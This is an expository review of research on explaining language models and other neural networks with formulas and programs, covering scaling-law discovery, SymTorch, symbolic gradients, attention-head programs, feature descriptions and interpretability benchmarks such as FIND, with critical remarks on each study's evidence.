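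Human and machine errors look broadly similar. For both, the most common kind was applying the right operation with the wrong property, such as colouring the rightmost shape instead of the rarest. But another Gemini model classified the errors, and the whole procedure chose the right kind only about three quarters of the time in a test with known answers. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates correlated at 0.30 to 0.34, while the model settings correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Similar kinds of error therefore don't show that people and models reason in the same way.

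### Formulas for AI systems as wholes

The best-known formulas for AI systems are scaling laws, which predict a model's error from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. A common form is L = E + A/Nᵃ, where L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became. Developers use these laws to predict how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it.

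*Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2025) collected the results of more than 5,000 published experiments and had language-model agents search them for formulas. A formula fails if it fits the smaller training runs but forecasts the larger ones poorly. The paper's own evolutionary agent, SLDAgent, gave more accurate forecasts than the laws that researchers had written. Since the experiments had already been published, the language model's training data may have included some of the laws or even the experimental results.

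Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for a formula that describes which outputs a language model tends to move towards as it keeps revising its own output. They treated each output as a state. In one experiment, each state was a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on), and the model had to turn it into another such word. After many attempts, the researchers could estimate the probability P(g|f) that the model moves from state f to state g.

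Their hypothesis is that these movements satisfy detailed balance, a condition from the physics of systems in equilibrium. If it holds, every state has a number V, its potential, and

log [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

The model then moves from high potential to low more often than the other way. Three states are enough to test this. Suppose the model goes from a to b four times as often as from b to a, and from b to c three times as often as from c to b. Under the hypothesis, it must then go from a to c twelve times as often as from c to a. If the last ratio were 1, the hypothesis would fail because no set of potentials could explain all three ratios.

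Two of the models could barely be tested this way because, in 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13. GPT-5 Nano produced 645, which gave 140 sets of three words with movements between every pair. These sets agreed with detailed balance within the measurement error.

The second experiment used an agent that does symbolic regression, with several language models and prompts. Its states are formulas such as a·tanh(bx) + c. Song and colleagues recorded about 50,000 movements between 7,484 formulas and estimated a potential for each formula. The two sides of the equation above had a correlation of 0.92, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers fitted the potentials to the same movements. If the formulas were linked in a chain without closed loops, some set of potentials would always fit perfectly. The sets of three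 are the real test, and they again agreed within the error.

Agreement with detailed balance also has a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that language models have a global sense of how far each state is from the goal. Detailed balance would hold exactly if a model ignored the current state and drew each new one from a fixed probability distribution, because it would go from f to g with the probability of g, and from g to f with the probability of f. The potential would then reflect only how often the model produces each output. To separate the two explanations, one would have to show that the model's next state depends on its current one.

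Song and colleagues then used another program search, based on IdeaSearch, to find a formula that computes the potential from the text of a state. After 4,000 rounds, the best formula had 49 constants. It takes into account how complex an expression is, whether its syntax is valid and how closely it resembles formulas common in the field. Among 9,769 frequent movements, the potential went down in 70%, up in 26% and stayed the same in 5%. This is better than random guessing, which would give equal numbers up and down. But these movements come from the same database as the search, and 49 constants are a lot for a rule that gets the direction wrong about a quarter of the time. A rule with no constants, such as "the next formula is shorter", would be a useful comparison.

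The most useful result for equation discovery is a side observation that the agent tended to move towards formulas with low potential even when they didn't fit the data better. In the published examples, a·tanh(bx) + c has a potential of −1.57, while the version with one more constant inside the tanh has 5.70. The potential roughly measures the proposer's prior, whatever the explanation for detailed balance.

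## Can formulas describe individual neurons and features?

A scaling law predicts the error of a whole language model but doesn't explain what any part of the model does. Explaining a part, such as a neuron, a feature or a layer, would take a formula for that part. Activations are easy to record, but a formula also needs numbers as inputs. Neurons in a language model respond to text, so someone has to choose numerical variables to describe the text.

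### Choosing the variables

Suppose a neuron is active on the names of days. A formula for its activation could use the network's inputs, activations from earlier layers, or measured properties of the text.

The network's inputs are the obvious variables for a formula when they are meaningful numbers, such as the positions of planets. But a language model receives token numbers, which are places in its vocabulary list. "Monday" might be number 6,000 and "Tuesday" number 31,000, and no simple formula in those numbers would pick out the days of the week.

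Every neuron already has an exact formula in terms of earlier activations. In the simplest design it is σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b), where the a's are activations from the layer before, the w's and b are constants from training, and σ is a fixed curve. But a neuron in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, takes 1,536 inputs, each the result of many earlier calculations, so the formula, though correct, doesn't show a reader that the neuron responds to days.

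Properties of the text are easier to read. A person or a program could record whether each token names a day (1 or 0) and how many words come before it in the sentence. But if nobody thought to record day names, the best formula might combine word length and capital letters in a way that happens to fit.

### Fitting formulas to recorded activations

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, present a software package that fits formulas to the components of a trained network. It uses PySR and no language model:

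1. The user marks a component and runs data through the network. SymTorch records what goes into the component and what comes out.
2. PySR searches for formulas that predict the outputs from the inputs, with a separate search for each output number.
3. SymTorch picks the formula at which the error falls most steeply for each added node, unless the user chooses another.
4. The formulas replace the component. The rest of the network can then train further to adjust to them.

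Formulas work well in small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. In one test, a network learned to predict how simulated particles move. One of its components takes the properties of two particles and computes how one affects the other. SymTorch recovered the true force law from this component in all four systems tested. The network's design helped because the pairwise forces had to pass through that one component. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without such constraints may spread one relationship over many components, none of which has a simple formula.

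In another test, a network learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, from a single simulated run. On 200 new runs, formulas derived from the network predicted the motion better than the network did. That is useful for physics, but it means the formulas didn't reproduce what the network computed, which includes its mistakes.

Sometimes no single formula fits a component for all inputs. SymTorch therefore includes SLIME, an existing method that fits a formula only near one chosen input. Tan and colleagues tried it on networks that predict house prices and the strength of concrete. SLIME matched the network better than LIME, a common method that fits a linear formula, did at all ten points tested. But at four of them, it did worse than a constant equal to the network's average output nearby.

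### Replacing blocks of a language model

Tan and colleagues also applied SymTorch to the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of the model's 28 layers has one MLP block, which contains the layer's neurons. PySR can't search for formulas with 1,536 inputs, so the researchers compressed each block's inputs to 32 principal components and its outputs to 8, then fitted eight formulas per block to 6,000 samples.

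They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity on the test text was 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose as they replaced more blocks, starting with those whose replacement did the least damage.

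| Blocks replaced | Formulas | Original blocks with the same compression | Blocks skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

The formulas did no worse than the original blocks with compressed inputs and outputs, so Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the loss. But in the second layer, which isn't among the ten, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by 1,982.

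The last column shows more clearly how much of a block's contribution the formulas recover. Skipping the least important block worsens performance by 0.57, while replacing it with formulas worsens it by 0.44, so the formulas recover about a fifth of the block's contribution. With ten blocks, they recover about half. Some of this recovery may come from reversing the compression, which normally adds back the block's average output even if all eight formulas return zero. Skipping the block removes that average. A fairer control would replace each block with its average output, or with a linear regression on the same 32 components.

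The formulas also explain little, because each variable is an unnamed mixture of 1,536 activations. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show which words or ideas the block responds to.

Tan and colleagues present the replacement mainly as a way to make models faster. With four blocks replaced, the model processed 9.8% more tokens per second. They write that no similar open model they tested beats the versions with one to seven replaced blocks on both speed and perplexity, but their figures support this only for up to four replaced blocks. Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the version with five replaced blocks and is 14% faster.

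### A formula for wrong answers

The choice of variables is easier when the prompt itself contains numbers. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert temperatures and count the 1s in a string of six digits. They then searched for a formula that gives the model's answer from the numbers in the question. For multiplication, SymTorch selected

answer = x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

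They interpret the extra terms in such formulas as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. The fraction in this formula looks more like a patch for a few bad answers. For about four fifths of the three-digit numbers, it is smaller than 0.1, so the formula is almost exactly x₀x₁. But the fraction becomes very large when sin x₀ is close to 0.053. With the constants as printed, its size runs from about 300 to 1,700 at 132, 223, 842 and 933, and it stays small at nearly all their neighbours. Nothing about multiplication makes 132 special, but a search that minimizes squared error can add a spike like this to fit one very wrong answer while barely changing the fit elsewhere.

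The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but the selection rule selected a longer one. Testing the model on new questions containing 132 or 223 would show whether the spikes predict real mistakes. Even if they did, the formula would describe the model's answers, not its individual neurons.

### Matching directions instead of values

A formula can also fail to fit a neuron that encodes a simple quantity, because the neuron may distort that quantity. Suppose a network uses the distance of a point (x, y) from the centre. A neuron could output x² + y², or exp(x² + y²), or any other function that rises with distance. Later layers can undo the distortion, so training need not favour the simple version. A search that compares a formula's values directly with the neuron's would have to find both the quantity and the distortion.

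Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, compares gradients instead. The gradient ∇f is the list of a function's slopes, one for each input, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. If the neuron computes g = φ(f), where f is the simple quantity and φ the distortion, the chain rule gives

∇g = φ′(f) · ∇f

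At any point, φ′(f) is a single number, so it changes the length of the gradient but not the line along which it points. Dividing each gradient by its length removes φ, and the search looks for a formula f with

∇f/|∇f| = ∇g/|∇g|

at every data point. For f = x² + y² and g = exp(x² + y²), the gradients at the point (0.6, 0.8) are as follows, along with those of a wrong candidate.

| Function | Gradient | Value at (0.6, 0.8) | Divided by its length |
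| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² + y² | (2x, 2y) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| exp(x² + y²) | exp(x² + y²) · (2x, 2y) | (3.26, 4.35) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| x² + 2y² | (2x, 4y) | (1.2, 3.2) | (0.35, 0.94) |

The first two formulas, x² + y² and its exponential, agree here and everywhere else, although their values at (1.2, 1.6) are 4 and about 55. The square root of x² + y² would match just as well, but it needs an extra node, so a penalty for length favours x² + y².

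Wetzel proves that matching gradients imply a shared quantity if the functions are smooth and the data fill a region without gaps. If the data form two separate clusters, a neuron could distort the quantity differently in each, and the gradients would still match. The equation also assumes that the distortion rises with f. A distortion that falls, such as −f, reverses the gradient, so a search should also accept exact opposites. The method fails when there is only one input, because every rising function of one variable has the same gradient direction.

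Text fits these conditions poorly. A slope measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but the change from "Monday" to "Tuesday" can't be made tiny. One can compute gradients with respect to a language model's activations, but that brings back the problem of having thousands of unnamed variables.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) applies the same idea to neurons in a latent space, the layer in which a network summarizes its input in a few numbers. The tests used Siamese networks, which learn to judge whether two inputs belong together. When the inputs are measurements of moving objects, for example, it is useful for the network to encode a quantity that stays constant during the motion, such as energy. The paper reports that the neurons correlated clearly with the known quantities. It does not compare its method with others,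 on the ground that no other general method exists. Fitting the neurons' values directly with PySR would still have shown how much the gradients add.

### A formula in terms of words and their positions

The order of words is a property of text that most lists of features leave out. If a network encoded a sentence by adding one vector (a list of numbers) for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same encoding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a formula that keeps track of order. It treats a sentence or list as a set of fillers, such as words or letters, each in a role, such as "subject" or "third from the left":

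E = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Here E is the network's encoding, and f and r are vectors for the fillers and roles. The product f⊗r is a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. W and b are constants that stretch, rotate and shift the result.

In the simplest case, each letter is one number (A = 1, B = 2, C = 3), and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If W and b change nothing, CA is encoded as 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC as (1, 3). In a real network, W mixes these numbers too thoroughly for anyone to recognise the pattern by eye.

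McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the equation to each network's encodings, then fed the equation's output to the part of the network that produces the answer. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and network type, and 97.3% in the other.

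The equation's success is informative because it doesn't fit well with every choice of roles. It was a poor match for a network that reverses lists when roles were counted only from the left. It also fit poorly when every letter had the same role, so the networks do encode order. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the successful scheme, which needs only 21, so the good fit wasn't just due to having more constants to adjust.

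Each number in E is the activation of one unit, so the equation also contains a formula for every unit. The activation is a constant plus one contribution per letter, which depends on the letter and its position. But the test measures only the network's final answers, so a unit's activation could differ from its formula without affecting the score if later layers make little use of that unit.

In language models, McCoy and colleagues first studied the activations at the full stop, because they hypothesized that a model summarizes a sentence there. They tested seven models, up to Gemma-3-27b, and report that the equation could replace the encodings with little change in the models' behaviour. They could also edit an encoding predictably. When they edited the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read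 "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", which shows that it uses the structure the equation describes.

The researchers chose the roles themselves, with no language model or automatic search, because they wanted to study how networks represent structure rather than which structure they represent. Their success criterion doesn't identify the roles a network actually uses. Positions counted from both ends include positions counted from the left, so a network that used only positions from the left would also pass. The equation is short, but W and the vectors contain many thousands of fitted numbers. A person can read the equation's structure but needs a computer to calculate how much a given word contributes to a given unit.

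### Formulas proposed by a language model

A language model could help with the step that people did here by suggesting which properties of a text matter. But few studies have had one propose closed-form formulas for parts of a trained network. *TNLearn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a language model as one way to find formulas for neurons, but uses the formulas to build new networks, not to explain existing ones.

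Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. Each connection in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network applies its own curve, learned in training, whereas a connection in an ordinary network multiplies its input by a constant. The nodes only add up the results. Every curve has one input and one output, so it is easy to plot and its variable is always clear.

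GPT-4o proposes skeletons for each curve in a loop much like LLM-SR's, but the prompt contains a picture of the curve instead of a verbal description. Once every curve has a formula, the method combines the formulas and simplifies the result with ordinary algebra software and GPT-4o.

One network learned to multiply x and y, which lay between 1 and 2. It can't multiply directly, so it used xy = exp(log x + log y). GPT-4o proposed the right form for all three curves, and the fitted constants were

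1.182 log x + 0.261,  1.182 log y + 0.339,  0.602 exp(0.846z)

where z is the sum of the first two. The constants look arbitrary one by one, but 1.182 × 0.846 = 1.000, and the remaining ones also cancel, so the whole network computes xy. A network with 2 log x, 2 log y and exp(0.5z) would do the same. This is the distortion that Wetzel's method removes, and it means that the formula for one curve is hard to interpret without the others.

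Harvey and colleagues also recovered xy/z and exp(sin(πx) + y²). In all three cases they knew the answer in advance, used data without noise, and pruned the network until only a few curves remained. The curves were logarithms, exponentials, a sine and a square, which any fixed library of functions would contain, so the examples don't show that a language model was needed. In separate tests on single curves with 3% random noise, GPT-4o's search returned an exponential for a cosine. A neuron's activations would probably be at least as noisy when plotted against one property of the text. Current language models also aren't Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, so their neurons don't come with one-variable curves to plot.

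### A structured language for features

For features in language models, researchers usually ask a language model for a description in words. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, make such descriptions more precise without turning them into equations. The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. A semantic regex has three basic parts:

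- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

These can be combined in sequence, listed as alternatives or made optional, and a context can restrict them to one subject. For example, the field "color" in the context "politics" matches "Green Party" but not "green apple".

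GPT-4o-mini writes a semantic regex after seeing the ten text excerpts that most activate a feature, and separate prompts to the same model score it. Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two existing methods that describe features in words, using GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language, but in GPT-2 the better of the two existing methods scored higher than semantic regexes on all six measures.

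| GPT-2 features | Semantic regex | Better method in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text written from the description activates the feature (clarity) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Description picks out the excerpts that activate the feature (detection) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Description picks out the tokens that activate it (fuzzing) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Description fits the text produced when researchers strengthen the feature (faithfulness) | 0.37 | 0.52 |

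The method in words saw 20 excerpts and the semantic regexes only 10, which may explain part of the gap.

Semantic regexes have a clearer advantage in consistency. The researchers described each feature five times from different samples of text. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, against 12.2% and 0% for the two natural-language methods. Identical descriptions make it easier to find features that have the same function. But semantic regexes are much shorter than the descriptions from the better natural-language method, with a median of 41 characters against 139, and short descriptions are more likely to be identical whether or not they are correct.

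In one study, 24 AI experts used a description of a feature to write phrases that should activate it and one that should not. For 9 of 12 features, they separated the two better with a semantic regex than with a description in words. One description in words was that "expected to" indicates anticipation about future events. This led a participant to think that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly. The researchers had picked features with accurate descriptions, so the result applies only to reading good descriptions, not to finding them.

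A computer can check a symbol exactly, but a reader has to decide what belongs to a field or a context. A semantic regex gives only a yes or no, while an activation is a number. One feature in the study responded strongly to days of the week inside full sentences and only slightly to "Monday" alone. Its semantic regex was only the field "days of the week", and many participants wrote single words that barely activated the feature.

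## Can programs reproduce attention heads?

Attention heads are better suited to exact explanations than features are, because a head turns a text into a grid of weights, and a program can do the same. The program takes the words and their positions as input, so nobody has to choose numerical variables first. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write such programs for the heads of four networks. Three of them, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, predict the next token from the earlier ones. The fourth, BERT-base, fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

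### From attention weights to a program

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers run sample texts through the network and record the head's attention pattern on each.
2. They put the strongest 2.5% of the weights into a prompt. A text of 40 tokens has a grid of 1,600 cells, so this would be 40 cells, or one per token on average.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 writes Python programs that take a sentence and return a full grid. It gets one round of feedback in which to correct them.
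4. The researchers pool the programs, test them on held-out text, and give each head the program that matches it best, whichever head it was written for.

The procedure cost about $150 for the four models, or nine cents per head. It involves very little search compared with an LLM-SR run, which tries thousands of candidates. The summary in the prompt suits heads that concentrate on one token at a time. If a head spreads its attention over many tokens, the top 2.5% would show little of its pattern.

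The score is intersection over union (IoU), which in symbols is

IoU = Σ min(aᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the real weight that token i puts on token j, pᵢⱼ is the program's prediction, and both sums cover every cell in the grid. Suppose a real row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The score is 0.7/(1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or 0.54.

That score seems low for a program that picked the right token because misplaced weight counts twice. If every row adds up to 1 and the program puts a share m of the weight in the wrong place, the score is (1 − m)/(1 + m). In the example, m is 0.3. A score of 0.79 means about 12% of the weight is misplaced, and a score of 0.40 means about 43% is.

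### How well the programs match

Hayes and colleagues measured the scores on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories in very simple English.

| Model | Heads | Mean score of the best program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% |

The abstract gives an average above 75%. The plain average of these three means is 74%, but the average over all 1,520 heads is 75.7%, because it gives the larger models more weight. Neither figure includes BERT, where most heads had low scores. An appendix also reports two lower means, 0.61 and 0.67, and describes Llama's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's mean being ten points higher. The averages are best treated as approximate.

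The number of programs also differs. The abstract's figure is fewer than 1,000, but the full library has 1,664, the same as the number of heads in the four models. Excluding BERT's 144 heads would still leave 1,520. The smaller figure may count only programs that were the best match for at least one head.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads with the best program for each while the network ran. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average across the three models, and the networks still did well on several question-answering tests. The researchers conclude that the method can almost completely capture the function of up to 30–40% of heads. They acknowledge that the programs do not fully explain any model and that a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%.

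### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads (138 of 144), the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. A few general programs may therefore cover many heads, which would help anyone who wants a short catalogue of what heads do. But showing Claude a particular head's weights rarely produced the best explanation of that head. The method works more like picking the closest match from a library of common patterns than investigating each head.

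In one especially common pattern, called an attention sink, most tokens put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text, even though it usually has little to do with them. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so the head learns to put the excess weight where it has little effect.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, measure attention sinks with a score s, the average weight that a head's tokens put on the first token. A program that always returns "all weight on the first token" has an IoU of s/(2 − s). If s is 0.9, this one-line program scores 0.82, which is above the mean for every model in the table. A high average could therefore come largely from heads with strong sinks. Subtracting the one-line program's score from the best program's score for each head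 would show how much the other programs add.

Hayes and colleagues partly address this by noting that many Llama heads that look alike differ in detail, because they mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. But the IoU is poor at detecting that other function. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, from which it copies almost nothing, and 0.1 on the subject of the sentence. The one-line program still scores 0.82, even though it misses almost everything the head contributes.

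### Replacing a head or deleting it

A replacement test is convincing only if the network needs the heads being replaced. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did as little harm as replacing them with programs, so the test gives no evidence that those programs captured anything useful. Heads that programs match poorly are replaced late, so the first quarter probably contains many simple heads, including sinks.

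Hayes and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that many high-scoring programs are not very complex, and that replacing a few heads may have slightly improved some models' question answering for the same reason that removing useless parts can. They say they aimed to show that a small library of programs can replace real heads, as a basis for a fuller account.

The researchers also ran a control with programs from the wrong category, as evidence that the choice of program matters. The categories include linguistic programs and positional programs, which depend on where a token stands. The control rules out the idea that any regular pattern would work. But a wrong program can harm the network even when deleting the head would not. If a head normally attends to the first token and copies almost nothing, a program that makes it attend to the previous word will add unwanted information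 at every position. Damage from the wrong program therefore doesn't show that the network needed the right one.

Deleting attention heads harms some models more than others. Sok and colleagues deleted the heads with the highest sink scores, except in the first and last layers. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Heads deleted | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
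| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.2, 11.3 | 64.8%, 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.3, 19.9 | 64.9%, 64.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.2, 13.6 | 71.6%, 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.7, 20.6 | 67.3%, 63.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by about a third in one model and more than doubled it in another, compared with a 16% increase for programs. This might favour the programs, but the models, texts and choice of heads all differ, so only a comparison within one model can show whether programs do better than deletion. The table also shows that accuracy is an insensitive measure, since Llama's fell by only about four points while its perplexity rose by 167%. Good answers after a replacement are therefore weak evidence that the programs match the heads.

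Inactive heads don't always show the first-token pattern. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of finding heads that contribute nothing on a given text. They switched off the heads each method selected and checked whether accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. On average across 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive ones. Some heads therefore have attention patterns that look meaningful but little effect on the network, so a program could match such a pattern perfectly and still explain something the network hardly uses.

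Replacing a head's attention pattern with a fixed one is a stricter control than deletion. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, using each head's average pattern over many texts, so every text got the same weights. They tested BERT and two related models on six language tasks, training a small classifier on top of the otherwise unchanged network. Replacing half of the patterns made little or no difference in most cases. Replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average, and the better models lost more.

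For RoBERTa-base, one of the related models, they also compared fixed grids with removing attention. The score for finding names of people and places was 0.92 with normal attention, 0.89 with the average grids and 0.57 with no attention. A fixed grid can reproduce a head that attends to the previous token or the first one, but its pattern can't depend on what the words are. The head's own average grid would therefore be a good baseline for the programs, because any improvement over it must come from using the text. These results are for older models that attend in both directions, and the classifier could adapt to the altered network, so the baseline might do worse in GPT-2 or Llama.

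### Where a head looks and what it copies

Even a perfect attention program explains only half of what a head does. The head's output at token t is

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ

where aₜᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is its value vector, the information that the head would copy from that token. The program supplies the weights, but the network still computes the value vectors. When an induction head looks at "Sally", a program can explain why it looks there. It can't tell us whether the head copies the name itself, the fact that it's a name, or something else. The surrogate works in the network partly because this other half is still in place.

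In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to explain both halves. They train sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each attention head in GPT-2 small, then look for rules that predict when each output feature is active. They don't use a language model to propose the rules.

Each rule uses two scores computed from the network's weights. The value score measures how strongly an input feature raises the output feature if the head copies that input feature. The attention score measures how strongly one input feature at the current token makes the head attend to another. For each output feature, the method takes the 100 input features with the highest value scores and pairs each with the 100 features that most strongly make the head attend to it. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores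 or by their estimated effect on a small sample of text.

In one case, the best pair was "If" earlier in the text and "then" at the current token, so the rule is that the feature is active when "then" follows "If" at any distance. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule, and report that about 100 such rules describe most features well. The rules work less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate the 100 texts that activate a feature most from 100 that don't activate it at all. Weak activations, which are harder to predict, weren't included.

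The method also finds absence rules, in which one word prevents the usual response to another. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but much less so if "twitter" appears in the text. This happens because the head's weights are scaled to add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that before scaling, "://" has a strength of 4 and all other tokens together have 1. The head then puts 4/5, or 0.8, of its weight on "://". If "twitter" appears with a strength of 8, that share falls to 4/13, or 0.31, even though the strength of "://" is still 4.

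More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an absence rule. When the researchers added the interfering word to texts that activated a feature, the activation fell, and it fell further with each extra copy. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate a feature most would probably miss such a rule, because those texts rarely contain the interfering word. A proposer that is given only the strongest 2.5% of weights has the same problem. Those weights show where the head attended, but they give little information about what would have drawn attention away.

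Some features follow counting rules instead. One was more active when the word "games" appeared several times. A one-line Python program can express this, but a skip-gram rule can't. Programs can therefore express more than these rules, though the rules have the advantage of covering what the head copies.

### Earlier explanations without a language model as author

Researchers were writing program-like explanations of neurons before language models could propose them. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas searched for logical combinations of known concepts, of the form "A or B, but not C", that closely match when a neuron is active. They applied this to image and language networks. Such a search can only combine concepts that someone has already labelled in the data.

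Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, avoided the list by building explanations from the neuron's own examples. Their method, N2G, starts with texts that activate a neuron most:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation and cuts away earlier text for as long as the activation stays at half its original level or more.
2. It masks each remaining token in turn. If the activation drops sharply, the token is important.
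3. It replaces important tokens with likely alternatives and keeps the new texts that still activate the neuron. DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words, suggests the alternatives, but it doesn't write the explanation.
4. It merges the results into a graph. Each path ends in a token that activates the neuron and lists the earlier tokens needed for it, with gaps where any token will do.

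Software can run a neuron's graph on new text to predict the neuron's activations, so the graph works like a small program. One graph shows that its neuron responds to "category: reptiles" when "idae", the ending of names such as Gekkonidae, appears earlier. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model took about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

Foote and colleagues compared N2G with two lookup tables. One stores each token that activated the neuron, and the other stores that token together with the five before it. The scores below are for the tokens on which a neuron fires, meaning its activation is above half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts, and F1 combines the two.

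| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Single-token table F1 | Six-token table F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Sixth | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G beat both tables in every layer, but its lead over the single-token table in the first layer was only 0.15, so memorising individual tokens explains much of what early neurons do. By the sixth layer, most of the firings N2G predicted were wrong. The test conditions were also favourable, because the network's design encourages each neuron to respond to one thing, and the examples used to build and test each graph all came from the 20 texts that activated the neuron most. Ordinary text would give N2G many more chances to predict firings that don't happen.

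The later layers are difficult partly because their neurons respond to ideas that many different words can express, while N2G matches exact tokens. Foote and colleagues suggest extending it to abstract concepts. A language model can help because it can write a program that tests for a verb or a punctuation mark without seeing every example. The attention study doesn't show how much this helps, since its highest scores could come mostly from programs that need no knowledge of language.

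## How do interpretability agents work, and how well?

When Hayes and colleagues asked Claude to explain an attention head, they chose the texts and showed it the strongest weights. Claude couldn't test the head on other sentences. An interpretability agent picks its own inputs, runs them through the network, and uses the results to revise its hypothesis before picking more. This should help most with absence rules, such as the effect of "twitter" on the web-address feature, because an agent can add words one at a time and watch the activation. So far, though, there is little evidence that letting agents run their own tests leads to better explanations.

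### Hidden functions with known answers

An agent's explanation of a real neuron is hard to grade because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. To avoid this problem, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions for *FIND* and hid the code from the agent, which can only choose inputs and see the outputs. The functions include 1,000 on numbers and 1,000 on text strings.

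| Type of function | Example | How the scorer grades the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric | absolute value of x, except on one interval | runs the agent's code and measures its error |
| Text strings | reverse a word, then change its last letter | runs the agent's code on 10 inputs, which must all match |
| Concepts | high for words about plants or winter sports | a language model tests the description |
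| Facts | country to capital, except in Asia | a language model tests the description |

For numeric functions, the scorer compares the two programs for x between −128 and 128. The agent succeeds if the mean squared error, divided by the mean square of the true function, is below 0.1. This test is lenient when a function stays far from zero, as is the similar measure in Merler and colleagues' work. If the hidden function were x + 300, a program that always returned 300 would pass with an error of 0.06.

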